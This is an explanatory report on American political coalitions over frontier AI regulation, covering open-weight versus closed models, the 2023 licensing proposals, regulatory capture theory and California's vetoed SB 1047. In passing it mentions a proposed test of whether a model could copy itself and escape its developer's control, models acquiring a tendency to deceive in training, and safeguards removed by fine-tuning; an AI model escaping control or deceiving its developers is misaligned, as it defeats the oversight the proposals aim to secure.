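# Political coalitions over regulating frontier AI models: licensing, open release and content rules

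## What is being regulated, and who takes part

Since 2023, legislators, companies and campaigners in the United States and Europe have argued over how far the state should control the most capable artificial intelligence models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The recurring questions are whether a developer should need permission to release a model, whether anyone may publish a model for others to copy and run, and what the law may require or forbid a model to say. Groups that agree on one question often disagree on another, partly on principle and partly because each rule would burden some groups more than others.

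### Open and closed models

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. The developer trains the model by running large amounts of text and practice tasks through it and adjusting the numbers until its answers improve. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Statutes usually identify frontier models by training compute, the amount of computation used to train them, and often add a revenue threshold for the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of American firms at the frontier at five to ten.

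Users can reach a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a chosen partner. The developer can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Researchers can examine it, and a hospital or a bank can run it on its own machines without sending data to a supplier. But nobody can recall the copies, and a competent user can often train the safeguards away. A closed developer can therefore easily accept a duty to shut down a dangerous model, while an open-weight developer would find it almost impossible to meet that duty after release. A developer that publishes nothing can still lose part of its advantage through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

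### Regulating the model, the developer or the use

A legislator can attach duties to a model, to the company that develops it, or to the purposes for which people use it. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Texas's HB 1709, under consideration until March 2025, would have regulated uses by requiring companies to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect a person's access to jobs, loans, insurance and similar opportunities or services. The AI Now Institute's *I. Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* lists other ways to decide what an approval regime covers, such as European-style risk classes or a company's place in the supply chain.

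Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the developer. They think rules on how AI is used apply too widely. On their reading of HB 1709, an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm. They also think such rules come too late for some dangers, because a customer can hardly detect a tendency to deceive that a model developed in training.

Ball and Ramakrishnan oppose rules based on individual models mostly because it is hard to measure which models should be covered. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better the longer it runs. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. It is also unclear whether a compute count should include failed training runs or the generation of artificial training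 data. A law could instead name dangerous traits, but developers would then have a reason not to look for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. A law aimed at developers could also address risks not tied to a single model, such as stolen algorithms or sabotage by an employee.

The argument is persuasive on measurement but weaker on coverage. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous capabilities may spread to firms well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer if that happens. This gap in coverage is probably widest for open-weight models, because a company that downloads and modifies a powerful model may spend very little on research. A statute can also mix the approaches, for instance by using a compute threshold to decide which companies it covers and then regulating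 the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan call that a sensible intermediate step.

Content rules govern what a model may, must or must not produce, or how its output must be labelled. They can apply to the developer, the company offering the service or the person who posts the result.

### Degrees of control

| Degree | What the developer must do | What the state must do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish safety plans and test results, or give them to an agency | Decide what the documents must contain and penalise false or missing ones |
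| Incident reporting | Tell an agency promptly when something dangerous happens | Receive the reports and employ people who can judge them |
| Outside audit | Let an independent examiner check its models and safety practices | Approve the examiners, or do the checking itself |
| Blocking power | Stop or withdraw a model when officials order it to | Find evidence of danger and defend the order if the developer challenges it |
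| Licensing | Wait for permission before training or releasing a model | Examine every covered model and decide |

Rules that demand more of developers also demand more of the state. Lawyers can run most of a disclosure regime, but a licensing office needs engineers who can judge a new model quickly. Some proposals would leave the checking to independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that the government approves or registers. The federal government's own evaluators work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

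Blocking power and licensing both let officials stop a model. If officials do nothing, a company can release its model under blocking power but not under licensing, so an understaffed or hostile licensing agency can hold up a release without ever finding a fault. Officials may also get much of the effect of a licence without a licensing statute, known as de facto licensing, through pressure, export controls or informal requests that a company is afraid to refuse.

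### The groups and their stakes

Closed-model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic want to release models on their own schedule, under rules they can predict. Slow licensing would hurt them, but a law requiring what they already do would not, and it might hurt a competitor. In early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), and one of them, a former congressional staffer, said that large firms may like to see their existing practices written into law so that rivals have to match them.

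Open-weight developers, of which Meta has long been a prominent American example, want to keep the right to publish their models. Chip and cloud companies often side with them because they sell the computing power that every copy of a model needs, whoever built it. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, also has an interest in export policy. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, a newsletter article, puts the cost of restrictions on Nvidia's chip sales to China at an estimated $50 billion and reports that the company raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 to $4.9 million. Cloud companies are harder to place because, as the policy analyst Lam Tran (2025) points out in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, they also own stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

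Startups mostly build on other people's models and employ few lawyers, so they fear losing free model weights and facing fixed compliance costs. Their investors share these fears and have money to act on them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned a British parliamentary inquiry against letting large AI companies form a "government-protected cartel". It has also opposed separate state laws, as have Meta and OpenAI. The usual proposed remedy is preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter.

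Safety groups such as Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund want to prevent catastrophes like engineered pandemics, very large cyberattacks and AI systems that nobody can control. They sell no models, but they can lose credibility. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, thought they had already lost some, because their advocacy had left some officials with a more urgent picture of AI-assisted pathogens than the evidence at the time supported. Their allies have also made them easier to criticise. When the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, it became easier to portray the bill's supporters as trying to slow AI down. But when leading developers backed the model evaluations that safety groups favoured, other critics called it regulatory capture.

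Rights and labour groups, such as Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, focus on harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination, fraud, lost work and concentrated corporate power. They favour consumer protection, bias audits, liability and antitrust enforcement. State legislatures are often their best hope for these measures, so preemption threatens them more than almost anyone else. Populist conservatives share their distrust of large technology companies and are willing to use the state against them. Tran's examples are Senator Josh Hawley, who proposed mandatory audits of algorithms, and the former White House strategist Steve Bannon, who attacked a federal bar on state AI laws as a gift to Silicon Valley. Populist conservatives can win over worried parents and workers, but they risk a quarrel with the technology investors in their own party's coalition.

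Civil-liberties groups, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and FIRE, defend speech and privacy against both the state and large firms. They may worry about a content rule even when it targets an obvious abuse, because officials could later use the same power against lawful speech. Free-market groups, such as the Cato Institute, R Street and the Abundance Institute, want little regulation of any kind, which becomes harder to achieve whenever a new agency or licence becomes normal. The two kinds of group often oppose the same bill, but a civil-liberties group may welcome a privacy law that a free-market group would fight.

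National-security officials want to know what a model can do in cyberattack or weapons design before an adversary does, and they want American developers to stay ahead of China. Early access to models would help with the first aim, and heavy regulation might hurt the second. Wei and colleagues, relying on one of their interviews and a press report, write that firms lobbying policymakers regularly present regulation as a handicap in a race with China.

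Others have grouped the participants more simply. *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* (Mehlman and Perault, 2024) divides them into optimists and skeptics about regulation. This explains how Andreessen Horowitz and the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, appeared side by side in a British parliamentary report, both warning that large AI companies would steer the rules. It explains less about their positions on breaking up technology companies. Tran uses three camps, "accelerationists", "safetyists" and "skeptics", and the skeptics regard AI as an ordinary technology with present harms. These camps better separate safety groups from rights and labour groups, but they have no obvious place for a civil-liberties lawyer or an intelligence official.

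### Regulatory capture, and bootleggers and Baptists

Those two organisations were warning about regulatory capture, a charge that people on every side of these disputes make. Wei and colleagues' definition requires both a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and industry influence that caused it. Lobbying alone does not qualify, and neither does a bad policy that industry did not influence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a broader definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who counts any process by which special interests affect state intervention. The two-part definition is more useful for telling good influence from bad, but it assumes some agreement about the public interest, and the 17 interviews produced 14 different goals for AI regulation.

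Regulatory capture can make rules too strict or too weak. In the classic account, from 1971, the economist George Stigler described established firms using regulation to keep newcomers out. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, raised this concern when he warned against "golden ticket" licences for large AI developers. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed instead feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of those thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars.

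Capture can also happen without corruption. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball observes that regulators find it hard not to defer to firms that know far more than they do. He adds that large technology companies have more often exploited existing rules than sought new ones to shut out rivals, which counts against the simplest version of Stigler's theory.

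The best-known account of how moral and commercial interests combine is *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) by Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. Reviewing regulations in the 1970s, he was surprised to find that industry representatives sometimes wanted to keep costly rules. He explains this using American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they objected to drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they removed the legal competition for a day. The regulators were content too, since the laws were easy to administer.

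In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that bootleggers care more about the details of a rule than its principle. They would back a ban on Sunday sales but not a ban on Sunday drinking. His real-world example was the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required expensive scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even one that burned clean coal. Environmental groups mostly approved, and so did eastern producers of dirty coal, whose western competitors lost the advantage of selling cleaner coal.

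The R Street Institute applies the theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and established developers under pressure from cheaper rivals as the bootleggers. It accepts that many of the advocates are sincere. The developers' incentive is plausible, but the theory fits opponents of regulation about as well, since free-market groups can supply a principle to investors who would save money if a bill failed. For this reason, Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some corporate complaints about capture. Yandle wrote that such pairs seem to be everywhere once one knows the theory, which is a reason to be cautious about treating a pair as proof of a bad rule. His point about details gives a better test, which is whether a company that supports a safety bill would still support it after an amendment removed the clause that burdens its competitors.

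### How positions become known

Testimony is the most visible evidence of where participants stand, but it goes out of date quickly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023. In May 2025 he returned with executives from Microsoft, the chip maker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave, and they pressed for minimal regulation, according to Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025). Open letters, such as those of July 2026 on open weights, show who will sign a common text, though their reasons may differ.

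Lobbying filings disclose how much a firm spent and which bills or subjects it raised, but the firm does not have to state which side it took. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* used these filings to count 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI at least once in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Many of the 3,570 worked mostly on other issues.

Consultation comments contain fuller arguments. Federal agencies must generally invite and consider written comments on proposed rules, and they also ask for comments before they have a rule in mind. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI consultations. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society organisations cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources at about three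 times the rate of individual firms, which suggests that companies leave some of the formal argument to their associations. Even a well-sourced comment may not change a rule, and the paper reports earlier research on 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

None of these records covers the private meetings and dinners that Wei and colleagues heard about. The researchers report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. They base this claim on press accounts and interviewed nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so it is better evidence of a pattern than of any one company's conduct. A firm can also praise regulation under its own name while its trade association lobbies against it.

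Sometimes a group appears to contradict itself because the text of a bill has changed. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by AI investors and executives, told CNBC that it supports New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier developers. It also spent about $8 million opposing Alex Bores, the assemblyman who helped lead the bill. Bores had pushed for a stricter version, and the group supported the act only after the governor had obtained weaker reporting duties and smaller penalties.

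## The 2023 proposals to license frontier models

The first prominent American plans to regulate frontier models were licensing plans, and two of the companies most likely to need licences were among the strongest supporters. The plans date from May to September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model. None became law, and OpenAI has since dropped the idea.

### Four versions of a licence

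On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman called for licensing in testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican. *Transcript* (Hendrix 2023) is a rush transcript of the hearing. Nine days later Microsoft, which had built the supercomputer on which OpenAI developed GPT-4, endorsed Altman's call in *Governing AI* (2023) and worked it out in more detail. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues 2023) discussed when a licence might become justified. Its writers included academics and employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. On 8 September, Blumenthal and Hawley released a short outline for legislation through Blumenthal's office.

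| Proposal | Who would need a licence | Threshold | Who would issue it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Developers of the most capable models | Computing power as the easiest measure, dangerous capabilities as the better one | A new federal agency | Specific safety tests before release, plus independent audits |
| Microsoft | Developers of "highly capable" models, and the data centres that run them | Computing power at first, capabilities later | A new regulator | Risk assessment, inside and outside testing, monitoring after release, and security standards for data centres |
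| Anderljung and colleagues | Developers releasing frontier models, and perhaps those training them | Potential for severe risk to public safety | A government regulator | Compliance with set safety standards |
| Blumenthal and Hawley | Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, or of models used in high-risk situations | No figure, but GPT-4 and facial recognition as examples | An independent oversight body | Registration, plus programmes for risk management, testing, data governance and incident reporting |

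Altman wanted licensing to apply to future models, not those of 2023. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. One of his proposed tests was whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control. He also suggested that the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents might trigger licensing. Blumenthal and Hawley's outline named GPT-4, so it would have covered a model that Altman's company already had on the market.

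The proposals also differed in what they tested. Altman's scheme included tests that a model could fail, while the senators' conditions mostly required the company to maintain certain programmes. A company with good procedures might still build a dangerous model. The senators' outline uses "register" and "licensing" almost interchangeably and does not specify when the oversight body could refuse an applicant.

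Microsoft's plan was the broadest because it also covered data centres. Training a frontier model takes so many specialised chips that a regulator can find where it happens. Data-centre operators would check their customers' identities, as banks do, and might report any computing use large enough for a major training run. A licensed model could run only for permitted uses in a licensed data centre, with monitoring after release. An open-weight model probably could not meet that condition. The plan would have suited a large cloud company with a closed-model partner, although Microsoft said other firms could qualify their own facilities.

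Anderljung and colleagues were the most cautious. They thought licensing existing models could burden developers more than the risk justified, but that if models became dangerous enough, it might make sense to regulate them like other high-risk industries. A licence to deploy a model would be closest to the licences those industries already use. They also considered a licence to develop one, because somebody could steal or leak a model before its release.

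The September outline by Senators Blumenthal, a consumer-minded Democrat, and Hawley, a populist Republican, briefly united unlikely allies. Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) backed its licensing regime, as did *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) from the Center for AI Policy, a safety group.

### The case against licensing

At the same hearing, IBM disagreed with OpenAI and proposed regulating uses of AI instead of licensing models. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, called for "precision regulation", with the strictest rules for the most harmful uses. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. For high-risk uses, they would also publish or attest to impact assessments that included tests for bias. Montgomery thought existing agencies could do much of the regulating, and she cited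 the European Union's draft AI Act as a similar approach.

Montgomery softened her position under questioning. She first told Senator Lindsey Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary, but said that some tools might "potentially" need a licence. She later agreed with Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine a specialised monitoring agency. Hirono raised the main difficulty, that the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a list of uses may be a poor guide to the model itself. Senator Chris Coons added that the existing agencies lacked money and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed.

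Dean Ball made a stronger version of Hirono's point in 2025, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Some safeguards depend mainly on the developer, such as checking training data for security vulnerabilities or making a model harder to trick into ignoring its rules. A hospital or bank that uses the model cannot do this work. Ball prefers voluntary private certification to state licensing, but his argument suggests that rules on uses alone would not cover these safeguards.

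Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, answered Anderljung and colleagues in July 2023 with the essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, which argued that licensing would shut out open developers. He compared a powerful model to a general-purpose computer, which nobody can guarantee against misuse, so a developer who publishes weights could never pass a strict safety test. Large companies would still have the unrestricted models in-house, and licensing could therefore concentrate the power that made the models frightening. Howard, like IBM, preferred to regulate how models are used.

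Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, organised a joint statement on 31 October 2023 whose signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the journalist Maria Ressa. They accepted that open models carry risks, but argued that public access and scrutiny tend to make technology safer, and that hasty regulation could entrench a few firms.

Altman had tried to address this concern in advance by telling Senator Jon Ossoff that models below the threshold should be exempt from licensing, so that startups, researchers and open-source projects could continue their work. The exemption would have protected hobbyists and university groups, but not a company that wanted to publish the weights of a frontier model. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether anyone should be free to do that. In 2025, Ball thought the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed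 the added risk, but that this could change with later models.

In June 2023 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against licensing in an essay called *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks*. They argued that as training gets cheaper, more people in more countries can do it, so a government would have more developers to find. They also feared that licensing would leave many products dependent on a few models, so that one flaw could cause failures in all of them.

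Microsoft's data-centre licences could work for the largest training runs, which are hard to hide, but not for the cheaper imitations that follow. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by about 400% a year. With hardware costs also falling, Ball expected a capability to become roughly ten times cheaper within about 12 months. On those figures, a licence could delay the spread of a dangerous capability but not prevent it. Even a delay has some value, since Ball argues that watching the frontier lets governments see what many other people will soon have.

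Many rights advocates thought the debate was about the wrong dangers and that present harms mattered more. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors had already argued this in March 2023, in response to an open letter that asked for a pause in training the largest models. They wanted attention on exploited workers, data taken without consent and concentrated corporate power. In October more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, complained that the coming British AI safety summit had sidelined the people AI already affected.

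The Blumenthal-Hawley outline included facial recognition, and at the hearing Blumenthal called mass job losses his "biggest nightmare". A law could cover both kinds of harm. The groups also objected to who had been invited to define the problem, and adding facial recognition to a bill would not resolve that objection.

Free-market critics thought it was wrong to require permission by default, and worried most about entry barriers and delay. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute attacked Microsoft's blueprint within days of its release as a move towards broad state control of computing. Licensing also faces a constitutional objection, because American courts are very suspicious of prior restraint, which means requiring government permission before someone speaks or publishes. In 1999 a federal appeals panel found that export licensing for encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint,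 although the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In 2023 it was far from clear that judges would treat trained weights like code that people write and read.

Supporters of licensing compared AI with nuclear power or medicine. Graham observed that nobody can build a nuclear plant without a licence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also testified, wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs before a company introduced a product to 100 million people. These comparisons hold only if releasing a model is more like selling a drug than publishing a book, and many critics denied that it is. Blumenthal favoured licensing but said that for every regulatory success one could think of five failures, and that the companies would outmatch a new agency without scientific expertise.

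### Would licences have protected the large companies?

The critics' most damaging charge was that OpenAI and Microsoft wanted licensing in order to keep competitors out. The investor Marc Andreessen made this charge in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, drawing on the theory of bootleggers and Baptists. Marcus had also warned at the hearing of burdens that "only the big players" could bear. Altman, speaking just before him, had said he wanted the regulatory pressure on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and had warned against burdens that his company could handle but a smaller one could not.

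The proposals differed in whether they would have exempted small firms. Altman's and Microsoft's thresholds would have excluded nearly all of them at first. A startup that trained a modest model, or built an app on someone else's, would not have needed its own licence. For scale, California's SB 1047 paired its computing threshold with a training cost above $100 million.

The Blumenthal-Hawley outline had no size exemption for models used in high-risk situations, so a company of ten people selling facial recognition might have had to register and run all four compliance programmes. The data-centre licences Microsoft proposed could also have applied to small cloud providers. A startup that needed no licence could still have lost access to free weights if the developer that published them could not get a licence.

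None of the four proposals specified a licence fee, but the practices of the companies that supported them roughly indicate what compliance might have involved. Microsoft had almost 350 people working on responsible AI, though most frontier licence applications would presumably have needed only a fraction of them. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it. A six-month wait could matter more than any fee to a startup funded by investors. The paperwork would add little to the costs of a firm already spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, but a delay could still be expensive.

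Exemptions can also shrink over time because, as Ball points out, a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover smaller firms when they reach that level, even though the frontier will have moved on. Altman told Ossoff that a computing threshold would have to change over time. Small firms would then have depended on officials to keep raising it, and the largest developers would have supplied much of the technical advice.

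Research on industry influence gives only limited support to the charge. Few of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed raised it. Agenda-setting was the channel of influence that came up most, in 15 of 17 interviews. That fits 2023 fairly well, because OpenAI's preferred remedy became one of the main things the Senate discussed. Later events also suggest that companies are better at weakening rules than at obtaining strict ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared state bills up to June 2026. The most demanding had failed, and more modest ones that resembled existing industry practice had become law.

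No licensing law passed, so the charge of regulatory capture can only be judged by the motives of licensing's supporters. Altman had volunteered exemptions for small competitors, which counts against the crudest version of the charge but is less reassuring about competition among the largest firms. When Booker asked him about corporate concentration, Altman saw both benefits and dangers, and one benefit was that fewer developers are easier to watch. Marcus feared that a few companies might shape people's beliefs with data that nobody else could inspect. Licensing probably would have made the industry somewhat more concentrated, and sincere supporters could disagree about whether that was a drawback.

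### OpenAI's retreat

OpenAI continued to support licensing publicly for a while. In a June 2023 submission to the Commerce Department, it supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. That same month, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. The two positions are compatible, but together they suggest that OpenAI found regulation easier to accept for future models than for its existing products.

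In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which did not require a licence, and said frontier safety was a federal matter. By March 2025 it was asking the Trump administration for a voluntary partnership between government and developers and for relief from state AI laws. On 8 May 2025 Altman appeared before the Senate again. Fortune (2025) reported that he still wanted "sensible regulation", but only if it "does not slow us down". According to the *Washington Post*, he also said that requiring government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

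Altman had made a version of his 2025 argument two years earlier, when he told Senator Peter Welch that an agency might slow American industry so much that China or somebody else made faster progress. He meant it then as a caution about how to design a licence, but by 2025 it had become his main reason for opposing one. Part of the change may reflect a reassessment of foreign competition, but OpenAI also had more products to release by then and faced an administration hostile to regulation. The public record does not show how much each of these mattered.

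### Why Congress passed nothing

Licensing seemed to have broad support in May 2023. The law firm Pillsbury counted Dick Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker among the senators who backed a federal AI agency at the hearing. But the senators' concerns ranged from election manipulation and lost jobs to the right to sue AI companies, and their support for an agency did not mean they agreed on what a licence should prevent.

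The September outline never became a licensing law. Inside Privacy (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023. But Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues led the chamber's work on AI, and they left most of the drafting to committees, according to National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away*. Their May 2024 roadmap called for at least $32 billion a year in AI research spending and did not propose a licensing agency.

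President Biden had meanwhile given supporters of regulation part of what they wanted without a vote. His executive order of October 2023 made developers report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but did not require them to get permission. This probably made a licensing bill seem less urgent. In the spring of 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King suggested federal oversight limited to the very largest models and to biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, shows that they had not decided whether an agency or a coordinating body should be responsible for it.

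After the 2024 election, the White House and the leading developers both favoured lighter rules, which left licensing with few powerful supporters. Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with a bill that would have required developers to put models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations through a federal evaluation programme, with a fine of $1 million for each day a model operated without clearance, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Federal oversight returned to the agenda in 2026 through bills such as the MONITOR Act and the White House's efforts to influence releases. By then, the 2023 assumption that the dangerous models were still some way off was out of date. Anthropic had restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, and CSIS describes reports that the model could find thousands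 of software vulnerabilities on its own.

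## California's vetoed safety bill and the state laws that followed

While licensing stalled in Congress, California nearly enacted SB 1047, which would have let the state sue developers for taking unreasonable risks. Unlike licensing, the bill did not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024 with the backing of safety groups including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Over the next two years, California, New York and Illinois passed narrower laws, some with the support of OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047.

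### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a computing cost above $100 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but the cost threshold would only have risen with inflation. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed cost threshold protects small firms better than a fixed number of operations does.

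The bill targeted "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included similar damage by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

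Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for dangers and when it would shut the model down. The developer would have had to follow this protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before release, it would have had to test the model and take reasonable care to add safeguards, and the bill would have barred release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, the developer would also have needed an annual outside audit. It would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general.

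No official would have approved the safety plan or test results in advance. But the attorney general could have asked a court for an order before any harm happened, so the bill gave judges a form of blocking power. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or imminently threatened public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model just above the cost threshold, those maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million. The state could also have sought damages. When deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety plan and how it compared with those of similar companies.

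### Why open-weight developers were alarmed

Several of the bill's duties were much harder for open-weight developers to meet, though no clause banned open weights. Publishing a covered model's weights counted as making the model available to the public, so all the pre-release duties applied. Somebody could then download the model and fine-tune it (train it further on new data), which might remove its safeguards quite cheaply. The early drafts made the original developer responsible for modified copies, with no clear limit on how much other people could change them before that responsibility ended.

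The same drafts required developers to be able to shut a model down, but did not clearly limit this to copies the developer controlled. On a strict reading, an open-weight developer could comply only by never publishing its model's weights, because it cannot recall published copies.

The bill's early legal standard would have been harder for open-weight developers to meet than for closed ones. Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes a "positive safety determination" in the bill as first proposed. To make one, a developer needed a reasonable belief that its model had no hazardous capability and was not close to having one, even after allowing for later modifications. An open-weight developer would have had to predict what thousands of strangers might do to its model, while a closed developer mostly controls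 those modifications.

Wiener and his colleagues changed all three points. The final text limited the shutdown duty to models and copies that the developer controls. Anyone who spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a covered model would have counted as the developer of a new one and taken on the duties for it. The text also lowered the standard from "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe to "reasonable care", and it reserved a seat for a member of the open-source community on the nine-member board that would have overseen the thresholds.

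The amendments addressed the shutdown objection but only partly addressed the one about modified copies. Read literally, the final definition treats a fine-tuned copy as a "derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so cheaper fine-tuning seems to fall outside it. But the developer's safety plan still had to cover the risks of later modifications, expressly including the removal of safeguards. A company that knew its safeguards would be removed within a week of publication would have found that hard to ignore when deciding whether a release was reasonable. Meta's largest open-weight model at the time, Llama 3.1, had used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so it was exempt, but a successor might well have been covered.

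### Who supported it and who did not

Anthropic's position changed as the bill was amended. In July 2024 it told an Assembly committee that it did not support the bill as then written (Anthropic, 2024). It mainly objected to letting the state enforce detailed safety standards before any harm had occurred, arguing that nobody yet knew which practices worked. It proposed requiring companies to publish safety plans but letting them decide the contents. The state could step in before any harm if a company had no plan, lied about it or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability.

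The letter defended this liability by arguing that a court would not blame a laptop maker for an attack planned on its laptop, because the maker could not have prevented it, whereas a developer can train a model to refuse. This is nearly the reverse of Jeremy Howard's 2023 comparison of AI models to general-purpose computers. Both analogies are reasonable for the products their authors had in mind, because training a model to refuse is a much better safeguard when users cannot retrain it.

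The legislature accepted many of Anthropic's requests. It dropped a proposed regulator called the Frontier Model Division, narrowed enforcement before harm occurs, and removed a section on uniform pricing. Over Anthropic's objections, it kept the 72-hour reporting deadline and the duty on cloud companies to check the identity of very large customers. Anthropic never fully endorsed the bill, but on 21 August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", while saying that the company was not certain of this (Anthropic, 2024).

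The other large developers mostly opposed the bill. OpenAI wanted the matter left to the federal government, and Wiener pointed out in reply that the company had not criticised any particular provision. Google and Meta sent him letters of concern, and Meta warned that the bill would make California an unfavourable place to develop AI, as ThePrint reported. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill on behalf of startups and open-source developers. Y Combinator, a startup investor, organised a letter in which more than 100 founders argued that the law should hold people who misuse a model responsible.

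Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have been covered by the bill, said the decision was a tough call but that California should probably pass it. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also supported the bill. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter of support, some of them against their employer's position.

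Opposition from Democrats in Congress was especially awkward for Wiener. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote that SB 1047 concentrated on hypothetical dangers and neglected demonstrated ones such as discrimination and misinformation. Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, worried about its effect on small businesses. They and six other California Democrats asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed, and Nancy Pelosi called it well-intentioned but ill informed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited both Lofgren and Khanna in its letter to Newsom. Lofgren's complaint resembled one that many rights advocates made in 2023, but some of those advocates wanted the bill anyway because it would have restrained large companies.

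### The veto

Both chambers passed the bill at the end of August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that a law limited to the most expensive models might give the public "a false sense of security", because a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous. He objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, so it would apply strict standards even to a large model's basic functions. He also thought it lacked a sound empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

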